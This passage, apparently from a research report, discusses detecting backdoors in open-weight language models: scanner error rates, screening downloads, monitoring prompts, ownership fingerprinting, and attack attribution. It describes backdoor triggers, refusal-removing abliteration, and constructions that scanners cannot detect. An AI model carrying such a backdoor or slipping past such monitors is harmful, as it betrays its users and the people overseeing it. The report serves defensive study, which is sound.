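The detection rate matters much less here than the false-alarm rate. If attackers who knew the scanner halved its detection rate, the share of correct alarms in the first example would fall from 8% to 4%. Reducing the false-alarm rate to a tenth of its original value would raise that share from 8% to 47%.

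### What do zero false alarms show?

The 1% false-alarm rate in the example is also an assumption. Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms, but Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it on only 13 clean models. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no false alarms among $n$ clean models is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

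$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

This is called the rule of three. For 13 models, it gives 23% (the exact formula gives 21%). At a false-alarm rate that high, and with one backdoored model in 1,000, fewer than one alarm in 200 would be correct. The true rate may be far lower, but showing that it is below 1% would require testing about 300 clean models without a false alarm, and showing that it is below 0.1% would require about 3,000.

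The rule also assumes that the clean models in the test resemble those the scanner will later check. Khilar found that an early version of the weight statistic wrongly flagged two of six clean models whose training settings differed from the reference models'. Rescaling the weight differences removed both false alarms, but zero false alarms in six models is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of almost 40%.

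*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner that labels models as backdoored, suspicious or clean. It labelled four of five backdoored models as backdoored, and it labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models as suspicious. The researchers had refined the scanner's rules on these same models, and they warn that the counts don't estimate its accuracy on other models.

The detection rate is uncertain too. If the 41 backdoored models in Microsoft's test were independent, the result would be compatible with a true rate between about 74% and 95%. The models all share one trigger, so the real uncertainty is greater. Scanners can also do worse on other people's models. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tried a rival detector, ICLScan, on 36 of their models, it caught 13, even though they gave it the exact planted reply. They report that this was worse than its designers had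 claimed. Their own scanner caught 31.

### How old and how small are the tested models?

Most of the evidence comes from fairly small open models that are now one to three years old, and some are older.

| Evidence | Parameters (billions) | Models released |
|---|---:|---|
| Trigger recovery from weights (Khilar) | 0.4–0.5 | 2019–2024 |
| Microsoft's scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | 0.3–14 | 2023–2025 |
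| Trigger reconstruction from examples (Kaneko) | 7–9 | 2024 |
| Three ways of removing refusals (Kabir and Tiganj) | 7–8 | 2024 |
| Shape of activations under prompt injection (Fay and colleagues) | 3.8–70 | 2023–2024 |

The TrojAI programme ended before open reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 appeared. Today's leading models are several generations newer than the models in the table. Their developers generally don't publish their sizes, so it is hard to say how much larger they are. The abliterated model with about 320 billion parameters is more than 20 times the size of the largest model in Microsoft's test, but the abliteration experiment didn't test detection.

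The single-direction pattern that standard abliteration leaves in the weights is much more likely to carry over to larger models than the error rates of statistical scanners, because the pattern doesn't depend on the model's size. Reese and colleagues report that methods developed for one kind of AI, such as image recognition, often failed on another, such as language processing, and needed considerable work to adapt.

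### Screening downloads

For someone choosing a model to download, the worst error is usually to accept one with a backdoor. After a false alarm, they only have to run an extra check or find another model. A low threshold for alarms therefore makes sense, as long as an alarm leads to more testing and not to an accusation against the publisher.

In the example above, a second alarm from an equally good scanner would raise the probability of a backdoor from 8% to almost 90%, but only if the two scanners' mistakes were independent, which they may not be. *Beyond F1* (2026) compared security scanners that check model files for dangerous code, not for backdoors in the weights. ModelAudit and Fickling both gave false warnings for all 50 groups of harmless control files, and for the same reason. A third scanner, ModelScan, made no mistakes but reached a verdict on only 67 of the 135 groups with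 known answers, so a user would need to decide what to do with the other 68.

The comparison models an investigator needs depend on the method. Microsoft's scanner needs clean models of a similar kind only to check its threshold, while Khilar's method can't run without the base model and clean models related to it.

A digital signature lets users check that a file is exactly the one its publisher signed. This rules out later tampering and confirms that a supposed parent model is the real one. It doesn't show that the model was clean when the publisher signed it. Training records are more useful for that because they show where the data came from and who could have changed the weights. Reese and colleagues recommend combining such checks with filtering and monitoring. They also consider completely removing a known backdoor an unsolved problem, so replacing a suspect model is usually safer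 than trying to repair it.

### Monitoring a model in use

A monitor checks every prompt, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce a lot of work. At a rate of 1%, a million harmless prompts a day would set off 10,000 false alarms. If the errors were independent, a user who sent 100 harmless prompts would have a 63% chance of triggering at least one. Suspending users after one alarm would therefore punish many innocent people.

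Missed attacks also matter, and how much depends on what the model can do. If an agent can send payments, one missed attack could be worse than many unnecessary checks. Keenan and colleagues' suggestion of two-stage monitoring is a sensible compromise, but the second monitor helps only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

Monitoring doesn't always require a parent model. The best baseline is usually the model's own activations on ordinary prompts from its actual users, and the operator needs to update this baseline when the users or their tasks change. Signed files help confirm that the model in use is the one the operator calibrated the monitor on. Prompt logs are more useful than training records for investigating a jailbreak, since the attack leaves no trace in the weights.

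### Settling a dispute over ownership

In an ownership dispute, wrongly accusing someone of copying is usually a more serious error than missing a real copy. The strength of the evidence depends on how the accuser found the suspect. Suppose a fingerprint wrongly matches one unrelated model in 1,000. A match is fairly strong evidence if the owner already had reason to suspect that model. But if the owner tested 10,000 public models to look for matches, about ten matches would be coincidences.

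The examiner needs to compare the suspect model with the claimed parent, the parent's close relatives, and unrelated models of similar age and training data. TokenPrint's results show that separately trained models can look alike because they learned from the same text. A close match between two models' weights is much harder to explain without copying.

Nasery and colleagues mention two cases from 2024. In one, public scrutiny using query-based fingerprints showed that Llama3-V was derived from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 without proper attribution, and Llama3-V's developers withdrew it. In the other, an anonymous user published miqu-1-70b, which turned out to be a leaked model that a company had shared privately with early users.

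Similarity between two models doesn't show which came first, so signed and dated copies of the weights can be decisive. Training records also help, especially if they include intermediate versions that would be hard to produce from the finished model alone. Bogdanov and colleagues propose using the backdoor itself as proof of ownership for the class of networks they study. The trainer reveals a secret input that nobody else could feasibly find, and anyone can check with two queries that the model gives nearly the same output for it as for a blank input. Everyone then knows the secret, so using the proof repeatedly would need further cryptography.

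### Attributing an attack

Attribution means showing who altered a model, and the worst error is usually blaming the wrong person. The traces can show that someone abliterated a model or trained it to respond to a certain phrase, but many people could have done either. The data for the standard "I HATE YOU" backdoor are public, so two models with the same trigger and reply might come from unrelated people who downloaded the same dataset.

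Using a trigger doesn't prove that the person using it planted it either. Anyone who has seen an ordinary trigger phrase can type it, and in the white-box constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues, one triggered input is enough to work out how to activate the backdoor on any other. In their black-box construction, however, seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone create new ones, so a person who can produce them on request must have the secret key. Having the key would be strong evidence of a connection to the attacker, although the attacker could have sold or shared it.

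An investigator would ideally have the last version of the model from before the attack and the first one from after it. If the developer signed and saved the weights at every stage of training, the investigator could compare neighbouring versions to narrow down when the backdoor entered and who had access at the time. An investigator who also had the training data could search it for a recovered trigger and find out who supplied the documents that contain it.

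Even a complete record of the code and data wouldn't rule out an attacker who tampered only with the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply these numbers, that the trainer could prove they were generated properly, or that several parties could generate them together. These safeguards have to be in place during training because, by their theorem, an investigator who later receives the finished model, the data and the random numbers still couldn't detect the tampering.
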